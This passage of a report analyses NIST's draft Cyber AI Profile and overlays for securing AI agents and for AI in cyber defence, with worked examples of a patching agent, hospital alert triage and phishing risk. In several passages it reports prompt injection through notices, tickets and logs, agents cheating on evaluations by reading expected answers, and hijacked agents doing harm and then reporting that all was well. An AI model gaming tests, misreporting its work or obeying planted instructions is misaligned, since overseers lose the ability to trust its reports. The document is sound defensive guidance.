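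The schedule has already slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST moved the target for the first two volumes to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, but the project page still listed neither in late October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Because the agent volume comes last, its final version looks unlikely to appear before the end of 2027.

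NIST develops the predictive overlay in three steps. It matches the attacks in its classification of attacks on AI to controls that would counter them, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and then adjusts controls for the use case. Each entry records whether the moderate baseline includes the control, which stage of the model's life it applies to, what NIST assumed, and which attacks the control addresses. The outline has 11 sample entries, five from the moderate baseline and six additions, and lists another 48 candidates.

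None of the 11 entries changes what a control requires, and only one, RA-05 on vulnerability scanning, fills in a blank. It recommends a scan when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. The other ten change only the "discussion", which explains a control without adding to its requirements.

This limits what an assessor can do with the overlay. In the discussion of AC-06, the control on least privilege, NIST applies the principle to AI agents and asks organisations to "consider" giving training pipelines, running models and monitoring agents separate identities. A company that put all of them on one account would have ignored the advice, but an assessor might still pass it on AC-06. NIST holds that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software, and the outline reflects that. If the agent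 overlay takes the same form, organisations will still have to write many of their own testable requirements.

A second difficulty is that the overlays cover only what AI adds to the moderate baseline. They assume an organisation has already put that baseline in place, which few private companies of 250 people have done. If the payroll company adopted only an overlay, it might filter its agent's output carefully and still have no reliable process for closing the accounts of people who leave. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption and intends to revisit it.

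The predictive outline is still useful for the patching agent, and NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. One of the outline's two examples is a model that reads sensor data, predicts when equipment will fail and creates work orders for repairs. The patching agent does something similar but also carries out the work. The outline's entry on impact analysis, CM-04, applies directly because its warning about small changes is much the same as the Profile's under ID.RA-07. The payroll company can also use CM-04(01), a candidate control on separate test environments, to describe its spare servers.

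SI-03(08), on unauthorised commands, is a poor fit. The outline suggests having software check incoming data for system commands, much as websites check for SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. This works for sensor readings, which should never contain commands, but genuine security notices are full of them, so software can't safely reject a notice for containing one.

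Even the finished agent overlay may not fit a patching agent closely. NIST's August 2025 concept paper used an office assistant that creates calendar entries as its example of an agent, according to the news site Executive Gov. An office assistant with the wrong permissions might leak an email, but a patching agent can open a server to the internet.

### NIST's other consultations on agents

Apart from the comment period on the Profile, NIST opened three other consultations in early 2026 that bear on agents:

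| Consultation | Open for comment | What the responses feed into |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary draft of the Profile | 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 | The Profile's next draft |
| Request for information on agent security | 8 January to 9 March 2026 | Voluntary guidelines and the agent overlay |
| Outline of the predictive overlay | 8 January to 13 February 2026 | The first two overlay volumes |
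| Concept paper on agent identity | 5 February to 2 April 2026 | A possible project on agent identity |

NIST's four requests for comment had separate deadlines and questions, so a company's response on agent security in March doesn't count as a comment on the Profile. The dates also help in judging suppliers' claims, because a supplier that says it "contributed to NIST's work on agents" may have answered any of the four.

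CAISI, the NIST centre behind the early hijacking study, ran the request for information on agent security. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), CAISI asked which threats are specific to agents, where existing cybersecurity methods fall short, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor an agent's access in the environment where it runs. It received more than 500 responses. CAISI's questions were more technical than the Profile and drew on its own tests of commercial products. By January, it had reported security flaws to three leading US AI companies, which had fixed them all. One was a chain of flaws that could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode.

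The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that also hosts the Profile, handles the work on identity. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), published on 5 February, asks what information should make up an agent's identity, and whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task. It also asks whether to tie an agent to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The payroll company had to answer most of these questions for itself when it set up the agent's account.

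The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *Shaping the future of AI security* that NIST proposed a demonstration in its own laboratories, using commercially available products, that would lead to a practical guide. That guide is some way off, as NIST is still asking on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether a demonstration is the best approach. NIST has released a summary of the comments and will now publish material and accept feedback on a rolling basis.

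Some advice is already available. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post by two of the project's engineers, argues that companies are repeating decades-old identity mistakes with agents because they want quick results. People lend agents their own passwords, give them permanent keys and leave the keys in settings files and logs. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

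The first post is especially useful on keys and access tokens (digital passes that a system issues after a login), many of which work for anybody who holds them. If an attacker copies the agent's token, the server can't tell the attacker from the agent, and the log will attribute the attacker's actions to the agent. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and allow only specific actions. It also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a method that requires whoever presents a token to prove that they hold a matching secret key, so a thief with only the token can't use it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

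### Three outcomes, with tests

SP 800-53A, the companion to SP 800-53, sets out three methods for checking whether controls work: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing the safeguard itself. NIST expects organisations to be able to use it with the overlays too. For an agent, the first two methods can easily mislead. Before the firewall incident, the payroll company's policy required approval for every firewall change, and its engineers would have told an assessor the same.

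The company now writes one requirement for each of three outcomes, using controls from the catalogue:

| Outcome | Controls | The company's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (PR.AA-01) | IA-09, IA-05 | The agent logs in only with its own account, and each key stops working within an hour |
| Permissions (PR.AA-05) | AC-03, AC-06 | The agent can run only listed commands, and none of them can alter a firewall rule without an engineer's approval |
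| Logging (PR.PS-04) | AU-03, AU-09, AU-11 | The log keeps the full text the model received for 90 days, and the agent's account can't change it |

An engineer who didn't build the agent then tests each requirement:

| Outcome | Test | Passing evidence | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Search scripts, settings and logs for the agent's keys, and try every one that is more than an hour old | A list of the places searched and keys found, with a refusal for each key | New keys expire on time, but a permanent key from the trial period still works |
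| Permissions | Log in with the agent's key and try every command that could change a firewall rule | The refusals, and a copy of the firewall rules before and after | The tester asks the agent to open the firewall, and it declines |
| Logging | Put an unusual phrase at the end of a long test notice, let the agent read it, and ask a colleague to find it in the log. Then try to delete the record with the agent's key | The complete notice, linked to the action that followed, and a refused deletion | The log has an entry for every action, but with only the agent's summary of what it read |

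A false pass is probably easiest to make when testing permissions. A refusal from the agent shows only that the model did not act on that occasion, and a prompt injection could make it act on another. The tester therefore has to bypass the model and use the agent's key directly. The tester should also take the list of firewall commands from the cloud provider's documentation, because the engineers had forgotten the command that edits an existing rule.

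Records of approvals are weak evidence too. A log showing that an engineer approved all 60 of last month's risky changes would look the same if the engineer had stopped reading them. NIST compares approving without reading to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim taps "approve". The company gets better evidence from the deliberately wrong firewall changes it already slips in among the real ones, because it can see whether the engineer catches them.

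For the logging test, the phrase goes at the end of a long notice because some logging tools cut off long texts, and an attacker could hide an instruction in the part that is lost. The company should also repeat the search on a record nearly 90 days old, because a new record can't show whether the company keeps its logs long enough.

Agents can also invalidate tests of their own work. CAISI has published examples of agents that used their tools to cheat on evaluations. If the payroll company stores the expected result of a patching test on a server the agent can read, the agent may find the result and report it without doing the work. The company therefore keeps its test scripts and answers where the agent's account cannot reach them.

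The company tests the agent before first switching it on and every three months after that. It also repeats the relevant tests after a change. A new version of the model doesn't require repeating the permissions test, because that test bypasses the model, but a new tool or command does. Each test record includes the date, the tester, the versions in use and the actual output, because the next person can't check a result recorded only as "passed".

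An agent could pass all three tests and still do the wrong thing. For example, an agent told to patch the reports server might instead restart the database server, which it also has permission to do. A reader who commented on NIST's first post objected that a company can lose track of whether an agent is doing what somebody authorised, even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. One remedy is to grant permission for each job separately. The post mentions a specification for this, Rich Authorization Requests, which could limit a token to one patch on one server. Setting this up would take the payroll company weeks of engineering, so for now it relies on the alarm that goes off when the agent changes something not named in its job.

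### Using AI to assess an organisation

Writing and checking requirements for 106 Subcategories takes a lot of time, and NIST has proposed using AI for part of the work. In August 2026 it released a preliminary draft of a guide to using generative AI for CSF analysis and reporting, and took comments until 15 October. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes the guide's three use cases, which are reviewing policies, describing an organisation's current state, and planning its target state. The guide provides structured prompts for turning plain-language input into CSF documents, along with practice files from an invented company.

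A model could help the payroll company by reading its policies, contracts and inventory in minutes and drafting a Current Profile, which the person in charge of security can correct instead of starting with an empty table. The model may also find policies that contradict each other.

Treating the draft as an assessment is dangerous. If the company had used this method before its firewall incident, the model would have read the policy requiring approval for every firewall change and probably recorded the outcome as achieved. A person who read only the policy would have made the same mistake, but the model would have produced 106 plausible entries in a morning, and the company would have had little reason to suspect any particular one.

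The risk is greater when the assessment covers another AI system. Some of the documents may be the agent's own reports of its work, and agents in the hijacking competitions did harm and then reported that all was well. If the same model runs the agent and reviews it, both may miss the same problem. Like an AI model that monitors logs, the reviewer could also follow a planted instruction, such as a sentence in a maintenance ticket telling it to record the agent's controls as effective.

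The company therefore lets AI draft entries but not decide that the agent has met a requirement. An entry can read "achieved" only if it links to a test that a person ran and signed. To check the AI reviewer, the company occasionally gives it a policy and a log extract that contradicts the policy. If the AI reviewer doesn't mention the contradiction, the company shouldn't rely on its other entries.

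### What applying the Profile is worth in law

The Profile creates no legal duties for a private company, and its current text is a preliminary draft. Even so, law firms and the accounting firm KPMG expect regulators and people who sue over security failures to use it as a benchmark. That is plausible for the final version, but the draft carries much less legal weight than the CSF.

Since May 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 has required the head of each federal agency to manage cybersecurity risk with the CSF or any successor document, which includes CSF 2.0. The requirement doesn't clearly extend to the Profile, which adapts the CSF to AI rather than replacing it. Agencies must also select controls from SP 800-53 under a separate federal standard, FIPS 200, and their assessors already check those controls one by one. The overlays may therefore eventually affect agencies more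 than the Profile does. The payroll company would have to follow either document only if an agency wrote it into a contract.

Several states reward companies that follow the CSF. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the CSF or SP 800-53. The law takes account of the company's size and resources, and the company has to prove that it qualifies. The dated test records would help it do so, because a policy alone wouldn't show that the company had followed it.

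The Ohio law doesn't mention the Profile. Companies have a year to adapt after a final revision of a listed framework, but the Profile doesn't start that period because it is a draft Community Profile, not a revision of the CSF. The Profile could still help indirectly. If a hijacked agent had leaked pay records, the people suing might argue that the company's programme covered its servers and staff but not the agent. The company could respond well to that argument by showing a set of Profile rows with tests.

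These protections are also narrow. Ohio's defence covers tort claims (claims for wrongful harm rather than broken contracts) that blame a data breach on poor security. It wouldn't apply if the agent took the payroll site offline and 3,000 people received their wages late, but no data leaked. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, which a court can add as punishment. A 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, so the payroll company, which has exactly 250, wouldn't qualify.

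In states without such laws, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can generally consider voluntary standards as evidence, though it doesn't have to follow them. Even a draft may matter, because somebody suing the payroll company could argue that the danger of shared accounts was foreseeable because NIST had publicly recommended unique, traceable identities for AI systems in December 2025. The company could reply that NIST was still revising the text. That reply will weaken once NIST publishes a final version, and weaken further if most similar companies adopt it.

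Regulators may prefer their own benchmarks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). It covers human control, suppliers, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit, and sorts agents into risk tiers. A bank that uses the payroll company will probably pass some of its examiner's questions on to the company, and the examiner will care more about the answers than about whether the company used the Profile to produce them.

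A company's own statements can bind it more firmly than the draft does. If the payroll company promises in a contract to follow the Profile, a customer can sue when it doesn't. If it advertises that it follows the Profile without having done the work, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive. In its answer to the customer's questionnaire, the company should therefore name the December 2025 draft, list the rows it applied and give the date of the last test. It shouldn't use the word "certified", because NIST doesn't certify anyone against the Profile.

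The same records can also be used against the company. A list of gaps shows that the company knew about each one, and a serious gap left open for a year without explanation would look bad in court. But without the list, security would be worse and Ohio's defence would be harder to prove. The company should record why it accepted each delay and who agreed to it, and ask its lawyer before sending the full list outside the company.

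## Using AI for cyber defence

The Defend column is mainly about how security teams use AI, although this report has so far drawn on it for advice on securing agents of every kind. A team has to decide which tasks to give to AI, how much the AI may do without approval, and how to check its work. An AI tool that can act also needs its own identity and narrow permissions, just as the payroll company's agent does.

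Suppose a hospital group has 12,000 computers and a small security team. Its security software raises 10,000 alerts a day, for events such as a login at an odd hour or a program contacting an unfamiliar address. Nearly all are false alarms, and the team has time to read only a few hundred.

### Which tasks to give to AI

Megas and colleagues divide the defensive uses of AI into four categories. The table gives one of their examples from each, along with how a mistake might affect the hospital group.

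| Group | Example | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mission assurance | Notice settings that have drifted from the approved ones | An engineer checks a setting that was fine |
| Prediction | Forecast when equipment will reach the end of its life | The group replaces a server too early |
| Investigation | Notice when an account behaves unlike its owner | An analyst overlooks a stolen password |
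| Response | Lock down a system automatically during an attack | A ward loses a healthy computer |

A person can question a mistaken forecast before anything happens, but a mistaken lockdown takes effect at once, perhaps on a computer that a nurse is using. The hospital group therefore starts by using the tool to look for drifting settings and unusual logins, and will consider lockdowns only after measuring how often the tool is right.

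The Defend cell for ID.RA-05 recommends this kind of evaluation to ensure that a tool is mature enough for its purpose before an organisation deploys it. The rest of the column has little that would help an organisation judge this. Five of the 11 Detect rows repeat, almost word for word, that AI spots unusual patterns faster than people and other automated tools, but none of the five gives a figure or mentions how many of those patterns turn out to be attacks.

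### The safeguards in the draft

The Defend column has many safeguards, but they are scattered across five of the six tables. The main ones are:

| Question | Safeguard | Subcategory (Defend rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Name the leaders who approve AI's defensive actions, and assign responsibility for actions such as automated blocking | GV.RR-01 (1), GV.RR-02 (1) |
| When is an output reliable enough to act on? | Set confidence thresholds and have people check | GV.OC-05 (2) |
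| Who checks what AI finds? | People confirm findings from logs, help analyse suspicious events and compare estimates of an attack's extent with known facts | PR.PS-04 (1), DE.AE-02 (2), DE.AE-04 (1) |
| Who checks what AI decides? | People review its output before risk decisions, validate incident reports and take over incidents it has misclassified | GV.PO-01 (1), RS.MA-02 (1), RS.MA-04 (2) |
| May AI change the network? | Require human approval or an automatic policy check | PR.IR-01 (2) |
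| When does AI lose its freedom to act? | Define conditions for disabling its autonomy and for going back to an earlier version | ID.RA-06 (2), RS.MA-05 (2) |
| How well is it working? | Measure precision, recall and how often people overrule it | GV.OV-03 (2), ID.IM-01 (3) |

Most of these safeguards require a person to check the AI's output before it takes effect, but the draft rarely explains when that check is unnecessary. The most useful guidance is in RS.CO-02, which advises organisations to decide which incident notices AI can send on its own and which need human review, such as those with legal implications. The same approach works for other actions if an organisation sorts them by how much harm a mistake would cause.

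The draft is inconsistent about AI's role in cutting off infected machines. Its introduction to Defend lists automated lockdown as a use of AI, but the Defend cells in the Respond table mention AI only for recommending containment steps. Whether an agent should act by itself depends on how often it is right, which the hospital group can work out.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

Of the 10,000 daily alerts, suppose 20 are real attacks. The group tries an AI tool that flags alerts it considers real. The tool catches 95% of real attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts, which gives these daily results:

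| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 200 | 219 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,780 | 9,781 |
| **Total** | **20** | **9,980** | **10,000** |

Only 19 of the 219 flags are right, so the tool's precision is just under 9%. Its recall, the share of real attacks it catches, is 95%. Precision is low because harmless alerts outnumber real attacks by 499 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless alerts produces far more flags than the attacks do.

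A supplier could make the same tool look much better by testing it on 100 real attacks and 100 harmless alerts. The tool would then raise 95 correct flags and two wrong ones, for a precision of 98%. The hospital group should ask what share of the test alerts were real attacks, or test the tool on its own alerts.

Accuracy, the share of all alerts the tool judges correctly, is even less informative. This tool's accuracy is 98%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. Megas and colleagues warn in the Secure cell for ID.IM-01 that accuracy often doesn't fully reflect how well a model performs.

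### Sending the flags to an analyst

If an analyst needs five minutes for each flag, 219 flags a day take about 18 hours, which three analysts on eight-hour shifts could manage. Reading all 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours, so the tool is very useful even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

Under this arrangement, a real attack may wait in the queue for an hour while it spreads. Analysts who dismiss ten false alarms for every real attack may also start dismissing flags without reading them properly. Sharing the AI's findings with their context and confidence scores, as described in DE.AE-06, is a partial remedy for these careless dismissals. An analyst who sees that a flag rests on a login from another country can check that fact first.

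### Letting an agent cut off machines

Suppose an agent immediately disconnects every flagged machine, and each alert concerns a different machine. It stops 19 attacks quickly but also disconnects 200 healthy machines. If staff need half an hour to check and reconnect each one, the hospitals lose 100 hours of computer use a day, some of it on wards.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a wrong disconnection, C, and the extra harm an attack does while waiting for an analyst, L. If p is the probability that a flagged machine is really under attack, disconnecting it at once is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. This means that p has to exceed C ÷ (C + L). With some invented costs, the break-even points are:

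| Machine | Cost of a wrong disconnection | Extra harm from waiting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $100 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Ward computer | $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% |
| Patient-records server | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

With just under 9% of its flags correct, the agent could reasonably disconnect office laptops, provided that rate holds for laptops, but it shouldn't disconnect anything else. The group can also lower a break-even point by making mistakes less harmful. For example, the agent could block a ward computer's internet access but leave its connection to patient records open, although an attacker already inside the network could still reach those records.

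A stricter threshold makes automatic action acceptable for more machines. Suppose the tool gives each alert a confidence score and the agent acts only on the alerts with the highest scores. At this setting the tool catches 60% of real attacks and wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless alerts, so the agent disconnects 12 machines under attack and two healthy ones. About 86% of its actions are right, well above the break-even point for ward computers. The other 205 flags, including seven real attacks, still go to an analyst.

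The agent saves the analysts hardly any time, because it removes only 14 flags from the queue and somebody should review those afterwards. Its main benefit is containing 12 attacks within seconds that might otherwise have waited an hour.

The group adopts these rules:

- the agent can disconnect a laptop or ward computer without approval if the score is above the strict threshold
- an analyst has to approve disconnecting a server or any machine that controls medical equipment
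- after ten disconnections in an hour, the agent stops and calls an analyst
- an analyst reviews each disconnection within 15 minutes and can reverse it with one command

The agent needs approval to disconnect a server even though 86% is above the break-even point for servers, because that point is based on guessed costs and a wrong guess could be very expensive. The hourly limit reduces the damage if a faulty update makes the tool flag everything, or if an attacker learns what triggers the agent and uses that to disconnect healthy machines. Ordinary code enforces all four rules, so the agent can't decide to ignore them.

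One way to choose between the two options in PR.IR-01 is to use an automatic policy check where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and human approval elsewhere. GV.OC-05 gives no value for its confidence thresholds, and a single value wouldn't suit both a laptop and a patient-records server.

### Checking that the tool still works

A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the tool is right nine times in ten. Before letting the agent act, the group runs a four-week trial in which the agent only records what it would have disconnected. The trial produces about 390 decisions for analysts to check, enough to estimate precision to within about four percentage points.

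Recall is harder to measure because missed attacks are among the alerts that nobody reads. If analysts read 100 randomly chosen unflagged alerts a day, they would find a missed attack about once every three months. The group instead stages 200 harmless simulated attacks and counts how many the tool flags. This probably overestimates recall somewhat, since real attackers try things the team hasn't thought of.

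In the general column of ID.IM-01, Megas and colleagues advise choosing measures that match an organisation's goals, and warn that an F1 score can obscure the results. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. The tool's strict setting has an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.16 for the original setting, but it is the wrong setting for deciding what an analyst sees because it misses eight attacks a day instead of one.

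How often people overrule the AI, another measure in GV.OV-03, also needs careful interpretation. If analysts reverse half of the agent's disconnections, the threshold is too low. If they reverse none, the group tests whether they are still checking by adding a few deliberately wrong disconnections of spare machines, as the payroll company does with firewall changes.

A tool can also get worse because of what it learns. GV.SC-01 describes an attack on defensive models that keep learning from daily activity. The attacker repeatedly sets off an alarm without doing any damage until the model learns to treat the behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it, then uses the same behaviour in a real attack. The hospital group's analysts dismiss 200 flags a day, so a tool that learned from their dismissals would give an attacker many chances to train it this way. Megas and colleagues suggest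 forbidding such continuous training or validating the data first. The group chooses to forbid it and accepts that the tool will adapt more slowly to new habits among staff.

The threshold also needs protection. Under PR.PS-01, which has a 1 in the Defend column, organisations should keep a version history of thresholds, prompts and guardrail rules. Without one, someone could lower the agent's threshold and nobody would know why it had started disconnecting more wards.

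### Agents that check one another

Megas and colleagues report that some security teams are experimenting with groups of agents that identify attacks together, act against them and check one another's work. Four Detect rows (DE.CM-01, DE.CM-03, DE.CM-09 and DE.AE-03) list teams of agents among the opportunities. Such teams could monitor networks, validate defensive actions and improve accuracy while reducing people's workload. The matching advice in DE.CM-01 is only to monitor and manage agents so that they remain effective. It doesn't cover how different the agents should be or what happens when they disagree.

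A second agent helps much more if it differs from the first. Suppose it reviews the tool's 219 flags, confirms 95% of the real attacks and rejects 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 18 real attacks and 20 false alarms, and precision rises from under 9% to 47%. But if both agents use the same model and read the same data, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If it rejects only half of the false alarms, 100 remain and precision is 15%. A prompt injection in the data could also mislead both agents.

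The hospital group would therefore have the first agent examine network traffic and the second examine records from the machine itself. The second agent would be built on another supplier's model. If the two disagreed, the case would go to an analyst. This setup costs more and adds another agent to secure, so it makes sense only if a trial shows that the second agent corrects the first one's errors often enough.

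### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal programmes and technology for Congress. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, draws on documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It finds that AI improves the efficiency of security tools, teams and operations. Generative AI can search source code for flaws, go through large amounts of network information quickly, and account for newly known flaws when scanning.

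GAO ran no trial comparing teams with and without AI, so its findings are better evidence of what defenders use AI for than of how much it helps. That benefit is difficult to measure at present because, GAO reports, there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's abilities in attack or defence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached the same conclusion about evaluation frameworks and added that there are no clear guarantees of how generative AI will behave. A trial on a buyer's own alerts is therefore more useful than a supplier's figures.

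Most of the problems the experts identified concern generative AI. They include poor or private data, cost, a shortage of staff with AI skills, and difficulty fitting the tools into existing systems. Several experts also mentioned fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

GAO lists 16 policy options without recommending any of them. One would require a human to authorise consequential actions that AI initiates. This is stricter than the Profile, under which an automatic policy check can be enough, and it could stop the hospital group from disconnecting ward computers automatically. Another would restrict the use of autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until it is certified.

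A third option from GAO is a fallback with predictable outputs for critical functions, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure. The Defend cell for PR.IR-03 instead recommends switching to a trusted version of the model, but that version may share the faults of the one it replaces, so GAO's option is safer for the hospital group. If the AI tool fails, simple rules can disconnect any machine running known malware. They would catch fewer attacks, but staff would know exactly what the rules would do. GAO also lists keeping skills current as an option. The analysts should work without the tool for one shift a month, because a manual fallback needs people who can still do the job.

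### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The numbers are better for finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude found 493 security issues in 25 real-world software projects. It also reports that some of these led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

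Fixes have not kept pace with the flaws that AI finds. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, selected organisations use the company's Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed after seven months, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

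The table compares the count in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with the later count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Published in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
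| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, but that percentage makes the project look worse than it is because most findings are candidates that nobody has checked. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by hand, and it called human checking the bottleneck. At that rate of about 1,000 a month, the rest would take nearly two more years. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Fixes in the ledger are about 3% of the published findings, which is a fairer comparison but still low.

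Since September, the ledger has gained about 4,600 published findings and only 15 fixes. Some fixes may be missing, because Anthropic didn't update the ledger between May and early September. VulnCheck counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Even so, volunteers who maintain open-source software are clearly receiving reports much faster than they can handle them.

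Attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck treats this as a weakness, but it is a poor measure of the project's value because the project aims to fix flaws before anyone uses them.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but VulnCheck questions how that figure treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. A duplicate can be a real flaw and still waste a maintainer's time. VulnCheck also says that Anthropic's new scanning service, which projects can join for free, leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see fixing flaws as the real bottleneck.

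The Profile gives this problem little attention. Its row on receiving and responding to reports of flaws, ID.RA-08, has a priority of 3 under Defend and only the stock phrase. An organisation that scans its own code with AI should give that row a higher priority. Suppose the dental software firm runs a scan and gets 120 reports. If a developer needs an hour to check each report and half a day to fix each of the 80 real flaws, the work will take one developer 11 weeks. The firm could have AI draft the fixes, but a developer would still have to review and test them. It would do better to scan the login and patient-data code first and fix those flaws before scanning the rest.

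## Preparing for attacks carried out with AI

The Thwart Focus Area applies even to organisations that use no AI. Suppose a furniture retailer has 400 staff, several shops, a warehouse and a website. It installs software patches on the first Sunday of each month, and two employees handle security during office hours.

### What AI changes about an attack

Megas and colleagues say that attacks that use AI differ from other attacks in three ways. The first is speed and scale, which can make the usual countermeasures too slow. The second is ease, because AI lets people with little skill attempt attacks that used to need an expert. They describe the third only as the "dynamic and optimized nature of AI". Their advice on containing incidents suggests they mean that an attack may adapt to avoid detection.

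Megas and colleagues give three examples of attacks carried out with AI. In the first, AI writes messages tailored to one employee, using what that person has posted online, or imitates a colleague's voice or face. In the second, it produces malware that security software doesn't recognise. In the third, AI agents run several stages of an attack, from surveying a network to collecting its data. Megas and colleagues also expect many such attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better, so the reported cases are probably an undercount.

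NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025), the slides for a September 2025 planning session, list ten problem areas for this Focus Area, including attacks through suppliers, attacks on physical equipment and floods of traffic that knock websites offline. The Thwart column covers the first two but doesn't mention floods of traffic. The retailer sells through its website, so it has to add that threat itself.

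### The 24 outcomes with top priority

The table groups the Subcategories with a 1 under Thwart by subject.

| Subject | Subcategories | What a defender should do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance and resources | GV.RM-02, GV.RR-03, GV.RR-04 | Reconsider how much risk to accept, pay for several layers of defence, and budget for more staff and training |
| Risk responses and changes | ID.RA-06, ID.RA-07 | Assume a higher level of risk from the start, and check even minor changes for new weaknesses |
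| Training | ID.RA-03, PR.AT-01, PR.AT-02 | Keep training current on AI-written messages and faked audio and video, with extra practice for people who handle incidents |
| Identity and access | PR.AA-01, PR.AA-05, PR.IR-01 | Expect more attempts to steal or guess passwords, and add layers such as multi-factor authentication and zero trust |
| Flaws and patching | ID.RA-01, ID.RA-04, ID.RA-08, PR.PS-02, PR.PS-03 | Find and fix flaws faster than existing policy requires, and scan or replace neglected software and hardware |
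| Unauthorised software | PR.PS-05 | Keep strict rules on what people may install on live systems |
| Detection | PR.PS-04, DE.CM-01, DE.AE-06, DE.AE-07 | Monitor continuously for new patterns of attack, and tell every team that an attack may affect |
| Incident response | RS.MA-03, RS.AN-03, RS.AN-06 | Look for signs that the attacker used AI, and use the findings to strengthen defences |

Multi-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Zero trust is a design that checks every request for access, wherever it comes from.

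Most of this advice is familiar, and eight of the 24 cells contain the stock phrase about standard practices. Beyond that phrase, three of them (DE.CM-01, DE.AE-07 and RS.MA-03) only refer readers to the Defend column, which is little help to a retailer with no AI security tools.

Response time has a surprisingly low priority. Speed is the first difference that Megas and colleagues mention, yet faster coordination during an incident (RS.MA-01) and isolating affected systems (RS.MI-01) each have priority 2. Searching an incident for signs of AI has the higher priority of 1. The retailer should reverse that order, because it may never find out whether a person or a model wrote the malware on an infected till, and it would disconnect the till the same way in either case.

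The column's references are also incomplete. Of the 106 Thwart cells, 43 carry a note that AI-specific references are still to come. These include 18 of the 21 cells in the Respond and Recover tables, so the sourcing is thinnest on what to do after an attack succeeds.

NIST had already noticed a similar gap. For the September session, it scored how heavily existing publications from organisations such as Google and MITRE emphasised each part of the CSF, on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk assessment scored 1.00 and data security 0.96, but staff training scored 0.08 and incident mitigation 0.00. NIST intended the scores only as a prompt for discussion, and the draft departs from them by giving both training rows a 1 under Thwart and three of the four data security rows a 3. Ranking training above data security is sensible here, because the first example under Thwart is the deception of staff.

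### Deceptive messages and stolen passwords

Suppose an attacker sends each of the retailer's 400 staff a personal message, and each person has a 2% chance of typing a password into the attacker's fake login page. The attacker would collect eight passwords on average and would almost certainly get at least one. If training cut the chance to 0.5%, the attacker would get two on average and still have an 87% chance of getting at least one.

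Training is still worthwhile, because it reduces the damage and encourages staff to report the message. But the retailer also needs safeguards that work after a message has fooled somebody. With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password isn't enough to log in, although an attacker may also trick the employee into giving up the code. For payments, the retailer requires anyone who receives a request to change a supplier's bank details to phone the supplier on the number already on file. This check works however convincing the request was, while training people to spot fakes will become less effective as the fakes improve.

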